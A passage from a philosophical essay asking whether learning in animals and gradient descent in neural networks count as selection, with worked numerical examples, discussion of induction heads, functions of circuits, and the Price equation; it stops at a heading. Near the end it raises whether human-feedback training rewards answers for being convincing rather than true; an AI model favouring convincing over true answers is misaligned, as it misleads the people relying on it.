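However, some versions of the lottery do allow an answer to Sober's question. Suppose the player keeps the same ticket throughout, rubbing out the wrong numbers and writing new ones. Had the winning sequence been different, that ticket would have ended up with different numbers, so the process explains why it has these numbers rather than others. If the player instead copies the correct numbers onto a new ticket each time, we first have to decide whether the last ticket in one history is the same ticket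 as the last one in the other, which is the problem we had with Ann. Arthur says it is irrelevant which method the player uses, and this is true for the length of the search but not for Sober's question. A neural network in training is like the ticket that the player keeps.

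## Theories that treat learning as selection inside one organism

An animal that learns remains the same animal while its behavior and some of the connections in its brain change. Over the past century, several psychologists and neuroscientists have explained these changes as selection within the animal, for example among its actions, its ideas or the connections between its nerve cells. If they are right, something similar might happen inside a single neural network.

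### Behaviors and ideas

Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) gives the example of a pigeon in a box with a button that releases food. The pigeon scratches the floor, pecks at various objects and occasionally hits the button by accident. Gradually it pecks the button more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, and it follows what Edward Thorndike (1911) called the law of effect, which says that behavior becomes more frequent when its results are good and less frequent when they are bad. The pigeon's behavior varies, the food selects button-pecking, and the pigeon retains a tendency to peck the button.

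B. F. Skinner, the best-known advocate of operant conditioning, argued in "Selection by Consequences" (1981) that it works by the same kind of causation as natural selection. He thought this kind of causation also explained how cultures evolve.

The resemblance can be made exact. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, describe models of reward learning in which the probability pᵢ of choosing action i changes at the rate

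dpᵢ/dt = ηpᵢ(E[R | i] − E[R]),

where E[R | i] is the average reward for action i, E[R] is the average reward over all the animal's actions, and η is the learning rate. An action that pays better than average becomes more likely. If there are only two actions and their average rewards differ by d, the better one grows at the rate ηdp(1 − p), which has the same form as the sx(1 − x) for long-beaked finches. The formula also implies that an action with probability zero stays at zero, however well it would have paid. The rule changes how often the pigeon does the things it already does, and something else has to explain how it comes to do anything new.

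Donald Campbell, another psychologist, applied the idea to thinking in 1960, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". A thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, checks them against some standard, and keeps the ones that pass. Blind variation need not be random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is searching blindly, because the order does not depend on which key fits. Campbell thought that when people go straight to a good idea, as they often seem to, they are using shortcuts found through earlier blind searches.

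*What Darwin Got Wrong* uses the resemblance between Skinner's theory and Darwin's as an argument against Darwin. If the two theories have virtually the same structure, and hardly anyone still believes Skinner's, why does everyone still believe Darwin's? But the same structure can fit one subject and not another. Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of Skinner was about language, and as Kingsbury points out, children learn the vocabulary of their first language without rewards for using words correctly. That is a good reason to doubt that selection by reward explains vocabulary, but it has no bearing on whether natural selection explains how finches evolved.

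### Antibodies, synapses and groups of neurons

The body can make antibodies that fit antigens, or foreign molecules, it has never encountered. According to instructionist theories, the antigen impresses its shape on an unformed antibody. In 1955 Niels Jerne proposed a selection theory instead, in which the body already makes small amounts of many different antibodies. When an antigen happens to fit one of them, the body makes many more of it. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, traces how this idea passed from immunology into neuroscience.

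Jerne suggested in 1967 that learning, too, might turn out to work by selection rather than instruction. He compared instruction to John Locke's picture of the mind as white paper on which experience writes, and selection to Socrates' view that learning is being reminded of what is already in the mind. A passage reproduced in *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* suggests that scientists tend to think of instruction first because it takes only one step, like a sculptor shaping clay. Selection takes two, because the variants have to exist before anything can favor some of them.

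In 1973, Jean-Pierre Changeux and his colleagues proposed a selectionist theory of synapses, the connections between neurons. The growing brain produces more synapses than it needs, in a largely random pattern. Activity then stabilizes some of them, and the rest disappear. In Changeux's words, "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus."

Gerald Edelman, who had worked on antibodies before he turned to the brain, applied selection to groups of 50 to 10,000 neurons. The groups differ in their internal connections, so several respond to the same stimulus, some more specifically than others. The stimulus selects the group that responds most specifically. That group's internal connections become stronger than those of its rivals, and the brain retains them. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among groups of neurons, and notes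 that Edelman himself supported the theory with evidence about synapses.

### Does the brain prune or build?

Much of the evidence for selection among synapses comes from experiments on kittens. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months and then recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of these cells respond to both eyes. In the deprived kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had been able to see.

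Hubel and Wiesel described the loss of connections from the covered eye as competition because it depends on activity in the other eye. If disuse alone caused the loss, kittens raised in complete darkness would lose connections from both eyes. Instead, they keep roughly as many cells that respond to both eyes as normal kittens have.

The synapses may be competing for a substance that the receiving neuron makes and that they need to survive. In a normal visual cortex, the connections from the two eyes separate into alternating stripes. Garson cites experiments in which extra amounts of the substance prevented the stripes from forming, while a shortage made the connections from both eyes decay. We would expect these results if the connections separate because they compete for a limited supply, although other mechanisms might also contribute.

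Other neuroscientists thought selectionists had overestimated how much of the brain's structure comes from pruning. Dale Purves argued that the brain builds the circuitry it needs as it matures, rather than selecting from an initial excess of connections. Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski made a similar case in 1997. On their view, which Garson calls neural construction, neural activity causes new branches and synapses to grow where that activity occurs. This growth is imprecise, so some pruning may still be necessary, but there is less to prune because the new connections are likely to be useful from the start.

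Purves and his colleagues pointed out that the number of synapses in the human brain increases from birth to puberty. If development consisted of an early burst of growth followed by a long period of elimination, the number should fall. Garson replies that selectionists such as Changeux had in mind repeated rounds of growth and elimination, which could leave more synapses at the end than at the beginning. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* reads the original theories as involving only one round, and cites evidence of repeated rounds as a sign that development is more constructive than selectionists had thought.

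Repeated rounds of growth and removal are compatible with either view, because the two sides disagree about how new connections arise. If new synapses form without regard to activity and activity then removes most of them, selection explains most of the final pattern of connections. But the final number of synapses could be the same with much less selection if activity guides the new growth.

In 1993, Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker found both selection and construction in the same animals. About a week after they deprived kittens of sight in one eye, the nerve fibers carrying signals from that eye were shorter and had fewer branches than those from the other eye. But the fibers from the seeing eye were also longer and more branched than in a normal kitten, and removing connections cannot produce longer fibers. Garson concludes that cases of both selection and construction are well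 documented, and that nobody knows which is more common.

### Selection without copying

In evolution and in the immune system, a successful variant produces more copies of itself. Francis Crick could not find a worthwhile counterpart to this when he reviewed Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* in 1989. Neuronal groups do not reproduce, so in Edelman's theory success strengthens connections instead of producing more copies. Crick accepted that this could be called selection of synapses, but said the same description would fit almost every theory of neural networks.

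Crick also objected to one of Edelman's simulations, in which a confused mass of connections became a set of fairly distinct groups. He thought the change was too great to count as selection among groups, and suggested calling it "group formation". This seems right if the groups did not exist at the start, though we could still say that selection among synapses produced them.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod, by contrast, thought Edelman's analogy was good. Fernando and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two definitions of selection. George Price's is broad enough to include choosing a radio station by turning a dial, or taking beakers of solutions of different strengths and changing the amount in each depending on its strength. John Maynard Smith defined a unit of evolution as something that multiplies, passes on its traits and sometimes varies when it does so.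 Edelman's groups satisfy Price's definition but not Maynard Smith's.

Does it matter whether anything multiplies? Fernando and colleagues tested this by searching for a controller that would guide a simulated robot towards a white triangle while ignoring a white rectangle, in changing light. A perfect controller scored 1, and random ones averaged about 0.02. Each method had eight million evaluations to work with. They got these average scores from the best controllers in each run:

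| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Population in which better controllers spread by copying, with mutations | 1.00 |
| The same method without copying, where better controllers got more of the trials | 0.38 |
| Single controllers improved by trial and error, with random restarts | 0.15 or less |

Copying helped because it moved more of the search to the best places found so far. But the researchers chose a difficult problem, with noisy scores and only a few good regions far apart. They acknowledge that on smoother problems, repeated hill-climbing from random starting points might do as well or better. None of the methods calculated a gradient, so we can't tell from this experiment how gradient descent would compare.

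It also does not show that the brain copies anything. Fernando and colleagues suggest that one group of neurons might infer the connections of another from the signals it receives and reproduce them, but they say nobody yet knows whether such units of evolution exist in the brain. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, a later paper in the same line of research, acknowledges that experiments have not demonstrated neuronal copying.

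Without copying, these theories look more like ordinary hill-climbing, and *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* describes the models from both Edelman's and Changeux's groups this way. Sebastian Seung's "hedonistic synapse" (2003) is a simple example. The synapse releases its chemical signal at random. A reward after a release makes later releases more likely, and a reward after a failure to release makes them less likely. Punishment has the opposite effects. On average, the synapse's behavior moves towards more reward, which Seung called stochastic gradient ascent. This process estimates the direction of improvement from random trials, whereas gradient descent in a neural network calculates the direction before changing anything.

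Garson thinks Crick was wrong to suggest that almost any theory of synapses could count as selectionist. For Garson, selection can consist of keeping some things rather than others, without any copying, but it has to occur within a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Suppose the synapse between neurons A and C grows stronger because A often activates C, while elsewhere the synapse between B and D grows weaker because they are rarely active together. If neither synapse has any effect on the other, they don't form such a population, so this is not selection.

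Many computational models include the kind of interaction Garson requires. They keep the total strength of a neuron's incoming synapses constant, so strengthening one weakens the others. But the rule Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 strengthens the connection from one neuron to another when the first repeatedly helps activate the second. It does not require any other connection to weaken, so Garson counts it as construction.

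His definition has a price, which he accepts. It excludes Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth, because neither strain affects the other.

### Pecks, tomatoes and concepts

David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn (2001) proposed a definition that was meant to cover evolution, the immune system and learning. Selection consists of "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", arranged so that the interaction causes some things to replicate more than others. Kingsbury adopts this definition but allows less accurate copying than the word "replication" suggests. In her version, B can be a copy or descendant of A only if:

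1. A and B share some properties;
2. A causes B to come into existence;
3. B would not have had some of those shared properties if A had lacked them.

She does not think these conditions are enough. Last week's food gave her the energy to get this week's food, and the two may share properties, but this week's food is not a descendant of last week's.

The copying requirement excludes rocks on a beach. Waves wear away the softer rocks faster, so the remaining rocks are harder on average, but no rock has offspring. Kingsbury calls this sorting. Sober's classroom would also be sorting by her test, although he used it to illustrate selectional explanation.

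The pigeon is a better example of selection, since its pecks at the button seem to multiply. One might object that an earlier peck does not cause a later one, because both result from some state of the pigeon's brain. Kingsbury points out that her mother's heart did not directly produce hers either, yet biologists regard the two as members of one lineage. If we exclude the pecks for this reason, we may have to exclude organs as well. She therefore allows that operant conditioning may well be a selection process.

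Her next example is a gardener who spends five years learning to grow tomatoes. The gardener tries two varieties in untreated soil and gives up on the worse one. She then grows the other in both more and less acidic soil. The more acidic soil works better, so she adds nutrients to it, and after several good harvests she believes this is the right method. The gardener's hypotheses seem to form a family tree, in which failed ones leave no descendants and successful ones leave improved versions.

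But the last hypothesis, which is the most successful, also leaves no descendants, because the gardener stops modifying it once it works. We could instead say that each planting is a copy of an earlier planting, or that each recollection of the hypothesis is a copy of an earlier one. Kingsbury thinks one of these descriptions might work, though we would need a more precise account of copying to be sure. She had to choose the details of the example carefully to get even this far.

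Much other learning does not look like selection. If you read that Paris is the capital of France and believe it, you may soon forget the typeface and where the sentence was on the page, but you needn't have considered and rejected the hypothesis that London is the capital. Kingsbury concludes that learning from a reliable source in this way is definitely not selection.

Concept learning is harder to assess because psychologists do not agree on how infants do it. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini has argued that infants start with many specific dispositions and that experience determines which develop. Kingsbury regards this as sorting because the dispositions do not multiply. A selectionist could say that each use of a concept is a copy of an earlier use, but this raises the same question about lineages as the gardener's recollections do.

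Her test is strict because it requires reproduction. A defender of Changeux could prefer Garson's definition, which does not require copying and so would include some synapses. It would still exclude the belief about Paris, because the beliefs that were supposed to compete with it may never have existed.

### What learned states are for

Kingsbury is mainly interested in whether learning gives beliefs functions. According to the selected-effects theory, a part's function depends on what past parts of its kind did that caused selection to favor them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart too deformed to pump blood still has that function.

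Some philosophers explain what a belief is about in terms of its function. Beliefs about protons are difficult for this view because natural selection cannot have favored a tendency to form them. David Papineau answers that learning is itself a selection process, so it can give new beliefs functions of their own. His example is a child who learns to say "blue" because adults respond well when the child uses it correctly. Kingsbury replies that babies can distinguish colors at four months, long before anyone could reward them for the right word. At most, the rewards could teach the child what "blue" means, and children do not need rewards for that either.

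Even if learning selects concepts, Kingsbury argues, a belief does not acquire a function just because the concepts it contains have functions. Suppose that a blade, a cog and a handle from other devices accidentally come together in a way that opens cans. Each part still has its function, but opening cans is not the function of the whole device, because nobody designed or selected it to do that.

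Ruth Millikan has a different solution. A chameleon may produce a camouflage pattern that no chameleon has had before, so natural selection never favored that pattern. The pattern derives its function from the mechanism that produces it, which natural selection did favor. Beliefs could similarly derive their functions from the mechanisms that form them, even if learning is not selection.

Garson accepts that such derived functions exist, but thinks they can be hard to identify. For example, people who can read have a brain area that responds to written words, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced it. It is unclear whether the area derives its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or for noticing correlations in the environment. Garson prefers to say that a trait's function is whatever activity contributed to its differential reproduction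 or retention within a biological population. If the synapses in the reading area were retained over others because they helped with recognizing words, then helping with word recognition is their function.

On this theory, construction does not create new functions of this direct kind. Imagine two readers with identical reading areas, one of which resulted from competition between synapses and the other from guided growth. Only the first would have a new selected-effects function. That is a strange result if we care about what the areas do, but less strange if we are asking why they are there. (Whether a circuit in an artificial network has a function raises a similar question about how training produced it.)

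Whether learning counts as selection may also depend on the level we look at, because a process can select among an animal's actions without selecting among the parts of its brain. Garson discusses drug addiction, in which drug-taking becomes more frequent at the expense of other behavior. He thinks this is enough to give drug-taking a function, which is partly to release dopamine in the brain. That would be true even if every change in the underlying synapses were construction rather than selection.

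### Why this animal is wired as it is

Learning changes an animal that already exists, so Sober's argument about natural selection does not apply to it. If the button had released no food, the same pigeon would still have been in the box, but it would not have learned to peck the button. The food therefore helps explain why this pigeon pecks the button rather than ignoring it.

Dretske made this difference central to his theory of belief in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose some state of the pigeon's brain indicates that the button is in front of the pigeon. Pecking is rewarded when the button is there, so learning connects that state to pecking. What the state indicates then helps explain why the pigeon's brain became wired this way. Dretske denied that the same is true of instinct. As with Clyde's clocks, natural selection may explain why so many animals have a certain innate connection,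 but not why a particular animal has it.

In "Dretske's Innate Modesty" (1996), Neander argued that Dretske had conceded too much about innate states, because natural selection can also help explain why an individual has its innate wiring. If it can, what such states indicated in an animal's ancestors may help explain the animal's instincts, and there is no sharp contrast between instinct and learning.

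Her criticism needs the Positive View, so it faces the difficulty about Ann. Dretske can avoid this difficulty for learning because we can change the rewards without changing which animal receives them. He can do this even if learning is not selection. If the pigeon's rewards caused new connections to grow, without any competition or copying, the rewards would still explain why this pigeon is wired as it is. Likewise, training explains why a particular neural network has an induction head, whether training selected the head from existing alternatives or built it.

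## Whether a gradient step is a selection step

To see whether training selects a network's mechanisms or builds them, it helps to look at a single update. A network with only two parameters is enough. It multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ (a weight is a parameter that sets the strength of a connection) and then by a second weight w₂:

y = w₁ · w₂ · x.

Suppose x and the correct output are both 1. Both weights start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is ½(y − 1)².

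### One update in slow motion

1. In the forward pass, the network computes its output, 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.
2. The output is 0.75 too low, so the error y − 1 is −0.75 and the loss is 0.281.
3. The backward pass works out how much each weight contributes to the loss. Raising w₁ slightly raises the output by half as much, because w₂ is 0.5. The loss therefore changes at a rate of −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375 as w₁ rises. The rate for w₂ is the same.
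4. The update moves each weight against its rate, by 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.0375. Both weights become 0.5375.

The output is now 0.289 and the loss is 0.253. After ten updates, the weights are about 0.849 and the loss is 0.039. After twenty, the loss is below 0.001.

The two weights get equal shares only because they started equal. If they had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the rates would have been −0.091 for the larger weight and −0.819 for the smaller one. The smaller weight would have moved nine times as far, because the network multiplies a change in the smaller weight by 0.9 and a change in the larger one by 0.1. In a large network, a single backward pass repeats this calculation layer by layer and gives the rate for every parameter.

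The procedure never tried a rival pair of weights, so it had none to discard. A trial-and-error method would change the weights at random, run the network again, and keep the change only if the loss had fallen. Plain gradient descent keeps each update without checking whether the loss fell. With a learning rate of 4, the first update would have taken both weights to 2 and the output to 4, raising the loss to 4.5, and the procedure would have kept those weights.

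One could reply that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it might have taken. This is partly true, because among very small steps of a given length, the one directly opposite to the gradient reduces the loss the most. For example, if the whole movement had gone into w₁, taking it to 0.553, the loss would have been 0.262 instead of 0.253. Arthur points out that "selection" implies only that there are several options, and that one can select a dish from a single menu.

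But in this sense, an engineer who calculates how thick a beam must be selects from all the possible thicknesses. Using the word this way would erase the difference between trying things out and working out what to do. The essay *Optimisation* usefully distinguishes behavior selected because it achieves an outcome from behavior guided by predictions about how to achieve it, though it allows that the two often mix. A gradient is a prediction of this kind, but it is reliable only for small changes.

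### Arthur's case for selection

Arthur nevertheless counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection. The system is the network, its features are the parameters, and its state is their current values. He argues that all three of his conditions hold:

1. The updates make the parameters vary randomly, since each update uses a random sample of the data.
2. States far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while states near it have small gradients and persist.
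3. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before.

He concedes that the gradient biases the variation, so it is not completely random, but thinks that including biased searches does little harm. He compares them to selective breeding, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions even though the breeder controls how the offspring vary. He also says that he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

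The bias alone is not a good reason to reject his argument, because Lewontin's conditions do not require random variation either. The comparison with breeding is less convincing. A breeder chooses which existing animals reproduce. Gradient descent is more like a geneticist who calculates which changes to an animal's genes would improve it and makes them in that same animal.

Randomness in an update is not enough to make it a selection step. Suppose the small network trains on two examples, both with x = 1, but with correct outputs of 0.8 and 1.2. The average gradient is the same as before, so an update that uses both examples moves each weight by 0.0375. An update that uses only one of them moves each weight by 0.0275 or 0.0475, depending on which example comes up. Training applies that update without comparing the two possibilities. Selection on the random part would require a process that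 keeps the better deviations from 0.0375 and removes the worse ones, but here the deviations tend to cancel out over many updates.

Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step, so it has no random variation, and two runs from the same initialisation go through the same weights. If Arthur's first condition requires randomness, full-batch descent is not cumulative selection, although in this example it reaches almost the same weights as stochastic descent by almost the same route. Randomness may affect which solution a large network reaches, but the small network fits its data without it.

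The second condition has a different problem, which is that a network can persist because it is bad. If both weights start at 0.01, the output is 0.0001 and the loss is almost 0.5, far worse than before, but the first update moves each weight by only 0.001. After 24 updates the loss has fallen by 2 per cent, and the weights take 43 updates to get past 0.5. If both weights start at zero, they never change. As with the finches' beaks, persistence doesn't determine the direction of improvement. The weights rise from 0.01 because the gradient is negative, and they would rise even if worse states always lasted longer.

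This slow start is also relevant to how circuits with several parts arise. Like the two halves of an induction circuit, each weight is useless while the other is zero. But if both start slightly above zero, each gives the other a nonzero gradient, and they grow together. Gradient descent therefore doesn't need to complete one part before starting on the other. Experiments would have to show whether real induction heads begin this way.

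### What could training be selecting?

So far the candidates for selection have been possible updates and the random part of each update. We could also look for selection among networks, parameters or circuits.

We can first describe each update as producing a new network from the old one. The new network meets Kingsbury's three necessary conditions for copying: it shares most of its properties with the old one, exists because of it, and would have been different if the old one had been different. But every network in the series has exactly one successor, so there can be no differential fitness among them.

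Parameters are more numerous, and they do vary. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as abundant variation and gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies beneficial patterns of weights and diminishes others. This account is hard to apply to individual weights. A network that starts training with a billion weights normally still has a billion at the end, and none of them has left copies. The useful values don't survive unchanged either. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both values change, and the smaller one changes more.

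Patterns of weights are a better candidate, and a circuit is such a pattern. Let us add a second path to the small network:

y = w₁ · w₂ · x + w₃ · w₄ · x.

The first two weights are 0.5 again, w₃ is 0.1 and w₄ is −0.1. The second path is harmful because it lowers the output by 0.01 when the output is already too low. One update raises w₁ and w₂ to 0.538 and moves w₃ and w₄ toward zero, to 0.0924 and −0.0924. The helpful first path now contributes 0.289 instead of 0.25, and the harmful second path contributes −0.0085 instead of −0.01.

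This looks like selection. Both paths existed at the start, and training strengthened one because it helped and weakened the other because it did harm. That fits Price's broad definition, which requires only that the amounts of things change according to their properties. The paths also have some of the interaction that Garson requires, since both contribute to the same error and that error affects how much each changes. He might still say that the harmful path has to disappear, or nearly disappear, before this counts as differential retention.

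Suppose that w₄ starts at −0.05 instead of −0.1. The second path is still harmful at first, and the first updates still weaken it. But w₄ keeps rising and passes zero at the eleventh update. From then on, the second path raises the output, so it is helpful.

A selectional explanation takes each member's traits as given, so it can't explain a change in those traits. Gradient descent follows the same rule whether it selects among existing members or changes their traits, and only a starting value differs between the two cases. So we can't tell from the definition of gradient descent whether a given circuit comes from selection. We have to examine what was there at the start and how it changed.

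### The same network, trained differently

Sober's argument about Ann depends on the claim that different selection would have either left her as she was or prevented her from existing. The small network, by contrast, would still have existed but with different weights. If the correct output had been 0, the first update would have lowered both weights to 0.4875. They are 0.5375 instead because the correct output was 1. The two histories share an initialisation and diverge at the first update, so the ordinary continuity that Helgeson finds in the half-marathon case is enough to identify the network as the same one in both.

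Cummins's argument also fails, because the gradient step uses the error of −0.75 directly to calculate both new weights, and those weights belong to the network that produced the error. None of this supports the Positive View, which is about natural selection.

Whether a network with a different history would be the same network depends on when the histories diverge. Suppose we ask whether this network would have formed an induction head if its engineers had given it one layer instead of two. The two histories differ before the network exists, so we can't use continuity to show that the one-layer network would have been this one. In practice this rarely matters, because engineers usually want to know what kinds of networks form induction heads, and they can compare two networks without asking whether either could have been the other.

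It matters more for circuits. Suppose we ask why a particular circuit copies the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, rather than the token two places further on. If we identify a circuit by what it computes, different training would have produced a different circuit rather than made this one do something else. Sober's argument then applies to circuits within the network. Training would explain why the network contains this circuit rather than another, but not why this circuit computes what it does.

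We could instead identify a circuit by its components, for example two particular attention heads. Then the same circuit could have computed something else, just as w₃ and w₄ formed the same path before and after it became useful. But training often combines components that did not work together before, and we may have no reason to call them a circuit until they do. A circuit that has already formed is easier to identify, because we can follow it from that point into two different continuations of training.

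Researchers have not settled which of these descriptions to use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. We can still ask most of the interesting questions about the network rather than about a particular circuit. For example, we can ask why this network contains a circuit that copies the next token rather than one that copies the token after that. This question has a clear alternative and does not require us to find the same circuit in two training histories.

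### How far training resembles growth

"Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The remark means that nobody designs how a network performs its task, so engineers know little about it and researchers have to study the finished network by observation and experiment, as they would study something in nature. The comparison to growth also fits because a single network persists through training while its parts gradually form.

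The comparison with development is less helpful for explaining why the parts are useful. A chameleon grows its sticky tongue inside the egg, and it would grow the same tongue if every insect outside had just died. The tongue is good for catching insects mainly because of selection on the genes of earlier chameleons, so the embryo starts with most of what makes it fit its environment.

A randomly initialised language model has much less to start with. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it typically predicts text about as well as a model that gives every token the same probability, with a loss of about 10.8 nats. Its later predictions about Mrs Dursley come from what it learned during training. If the engineers had trained it on French railway timetables, it would have learned to fit those instead.

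The difference is one of degree. Engineers choose a network's architecture and learning rate partly because similar choices worked in earlier networks, so the network benefits from past successes. For example, a standard induction head needs at least two layers, which engineers chose to include. Animals also depend on experience as they grow, as the kittens with one covered eye showed. But having two layers does not guarantee an induction head. If the training text contained no repeated sequences, copying what followed an earlier occurrence would not help, and the same architecture would presumably learn something else.

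The comparison also has no obvious counterpart to the genome. The parameters contain most of what makes a trained network good at its task, but training changes them constantly, whereas an animal's genes stay much the same throughout its life. The architecture and training code stay fixed, as a genome does, but they contain almost no information about which words follow which.

### Is learning a third kind of explanation?

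An account of training is developmental by Sober's definition, because it explains how an individual network acquired its traits. An account of how a chameleon's tongue grows is also developmental, but it doesn't explain why the tongue suits the chameleon's habitat. For that, we have to look at earlier chameleons. An induction head's own history, however, can explain why the head suits English text. Changes towards the head lowered the loss, and because they did, the training rule made more changes of the same kind.

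We can therefore reasonably treat learning from error as a distinct kind of developmental explanation. It follows the changes in one individual, as an account of growth does, and explains them by their usefulness, as an account of selection does, but it requires neither an inherited plan nor a population.

*Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* treats a learning rule as a policy for moving across a partly observed landscape whose height represents loss, and identifies the best policy under various assumptions. In this framework, gradient descent is the best policy when planning only a short way ahead. Planning further ahead leads to momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.

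This explains why gradient descent is a sensible rule, but not why a particular circuit forms. It does suggest that if each step depends only on the loss near the current weights, a circuit's eventual usefulness can't explain its early stages. Each stage must have reduced the loss at the time, or been a side effect of something that did. Neander's argument needs a series of useful steps for the same reason. The steps can be much smaller in gradient descent, because chance can easily eliminate a mutation with a tiny advantage, whereas full-batch gradient descent responds to any nonzero slope, as it did when both weights were 0.01.

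To explain a circuit this way, we would need to follow it through training. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, research on the mechanisms inside networks has mostly described what trained networks have learned, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form.

### What a circuit is for

If training is not always selection, it is unclear whether circuits have selected-effects functions. Yet an induction head certainly seems to be for something. Training strengthened the head because copying earlier tokens lowered the loss on average. The worse predictions it caused in cases like "Mrs Potter" are a side effect, like the heart's noise.

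The definition of function by Neander that *Learning and Selection* quotes refers to what parts of the same type did for an organism's ancestors. It excludes the parts of a network trained from random values, because such a network has no ancestors in this sense. Garson's definition also allows for retention within a population, so the helpful path in the small network, which grew while its harmful neighbor shrank, might have a function under it. It would be harder to argue that the path that changed from harmful to helpful has one, even if both paths ended up doing the same thing.

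Networks are also artifacts, and artifacts can get their functions from the people who make them. *Learning and Selection Processes* (2010) sets such functions aside when it applies the selected-effects approach to evolution and animal learning. But the engineers who trained the first models with induction heads did not intend the models to have them, so the engineers' intentions can't directly give the heads a function.

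Millikan's idea of a derived function seems more promising. Engineers designed the training procedure to reduce the loss, and a circuit could derive its function from that procedure, as a chameleon's new pattern derives its function from the mechanism for camouflage. Then it wouldn't matter whether training had selected the circuit or built it. But this shows only that the circuit has the function of helping to reduce the loss on the training data. We would need a further argument to show that its function is to track something in the world.

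In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a language model can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. For this, the model would need states that carry information about the world and also have a suitable function. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire. Natural selection gave neurons in the visual cortex the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

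Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text can supply the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have said or written, and a language model likewise gets its information from what people have written. It is harder to account for the function, because predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model can succeed at it by predicting a false sentence that someone wrote.

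Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that this second model scores highly. They argue that because the standards include truthfulness, the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

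In 2023 they thought that training more clearly involved something like learning than the relevant kind of selection, and pointed out that learning is enough on some prominent theories. But according to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), their later position requires a history of selection that gives internal states the function of carrying information. If so, the argument depends on whether training selects those states, and the two-path network suggests that the answer could differ between circuits.

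Training on human feedback makes selection more plausible, at least among answers. Several answers to one prompt compete, and training makes answers like the successful ones more frequent, much as food does with the pigeon's pecks. Garson's example of drug addiction suggests that this could give kinds of answers a function even if gradient descent built all the circuits that produce them. Showing that the circuits' internal states have functions of their own would take a further argument.

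It is also unclear whether answers were rewarded for being true or for being convincing. People ranked an answer highly because they judged it to be true, and they were sometimes wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of representing something even if it gets it wrong most of the time, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. But fleeing evolved because some predators were real and killed the animals that stayed, regardless of what anyone believed. The reward in training depends on what people believe, so a false but convincing answer earns the same reward as a true one. If nearly all the rewarded answers were both true and convincing, the history of training may not determine whether the model's answers are supposed to be true or convincing. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference to the world is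 the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

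## Selecting among populations of networks

Gradient descent improves one network. An engineer could instead make many networks, score them all, and copy the better ones more, which is selection in the ordinary sense. If the networks differ only slightly, both methods move the parameters in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount. Whether this makes gradient descent a form of natural selection depends on exactly which features of the two processes match mathematically.

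### From the Price equation to a gradient step

George Price, whose broad definition of selection includes choosing a radio station, also found an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait. If offspring are exact copies of their parents,

Δ(mean θ) = Cov(w, θ) / (mean w),

where θ is the trait and w is fitness, the number of copies a member leaves. The covariance is positive if members with a high θ tend to leave more copies, and then the average rises.

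Let θ be a single parameter in a large population of networks. Its values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ². A network with loss L has fitness exp(−βL), so a higher β means stronger selection. The gradient appears in three steps:

1. In a narrow population, the loss is almost a straight line across the values that occur: L(θ) ≈ L(μ) + L′(μ)(θ − μ).
2. Fitness is then almost a straight line too: w(θ) ≈ w(μ)[1 − βL′(μ)(θ − μ)]. Its covariance with θ is −w(μ)βL′(μ)σ².
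3. Mean fitness is about w(μ). Dividing by it gives Δμ ≈ −βσ²L′(μ).

This is a gradient step with learning rate βσ². With many parameters that vary independently by the same amount, it becomes −βσ²∇L.

Suppose the loss is ½(θ − 3)², the mean starts at 0, and the variance is 0.01. The slope at 0 is −3, and one round gives these results:

| Strength of selection β | Learning rate βσ² | Move by gradient descent | Move by selection | Variance after selection |
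|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.273 | 0.0091 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0300 | 0.0297 | 0.0099 |

The match is better when selection is weak. Selection also differs from gradient descent in using up variation, as the last column shows. After ten rounds at β = 10 with no new variation, the variance would fall to 0.005 and the mean would reach 1.50, while gradient descent would reach 1.95. If mutation restored the variance to 0.01 after each round, the mean would reach 1.84.

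Even these figures overstate what selection without mutation can achieve, because they assume an infinite population. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the best of a million networks would start at about 0.5, and selection could never raise the average above that. Gradient descent can move a network to 0.5 even if none started there.

### What the equation leaves open

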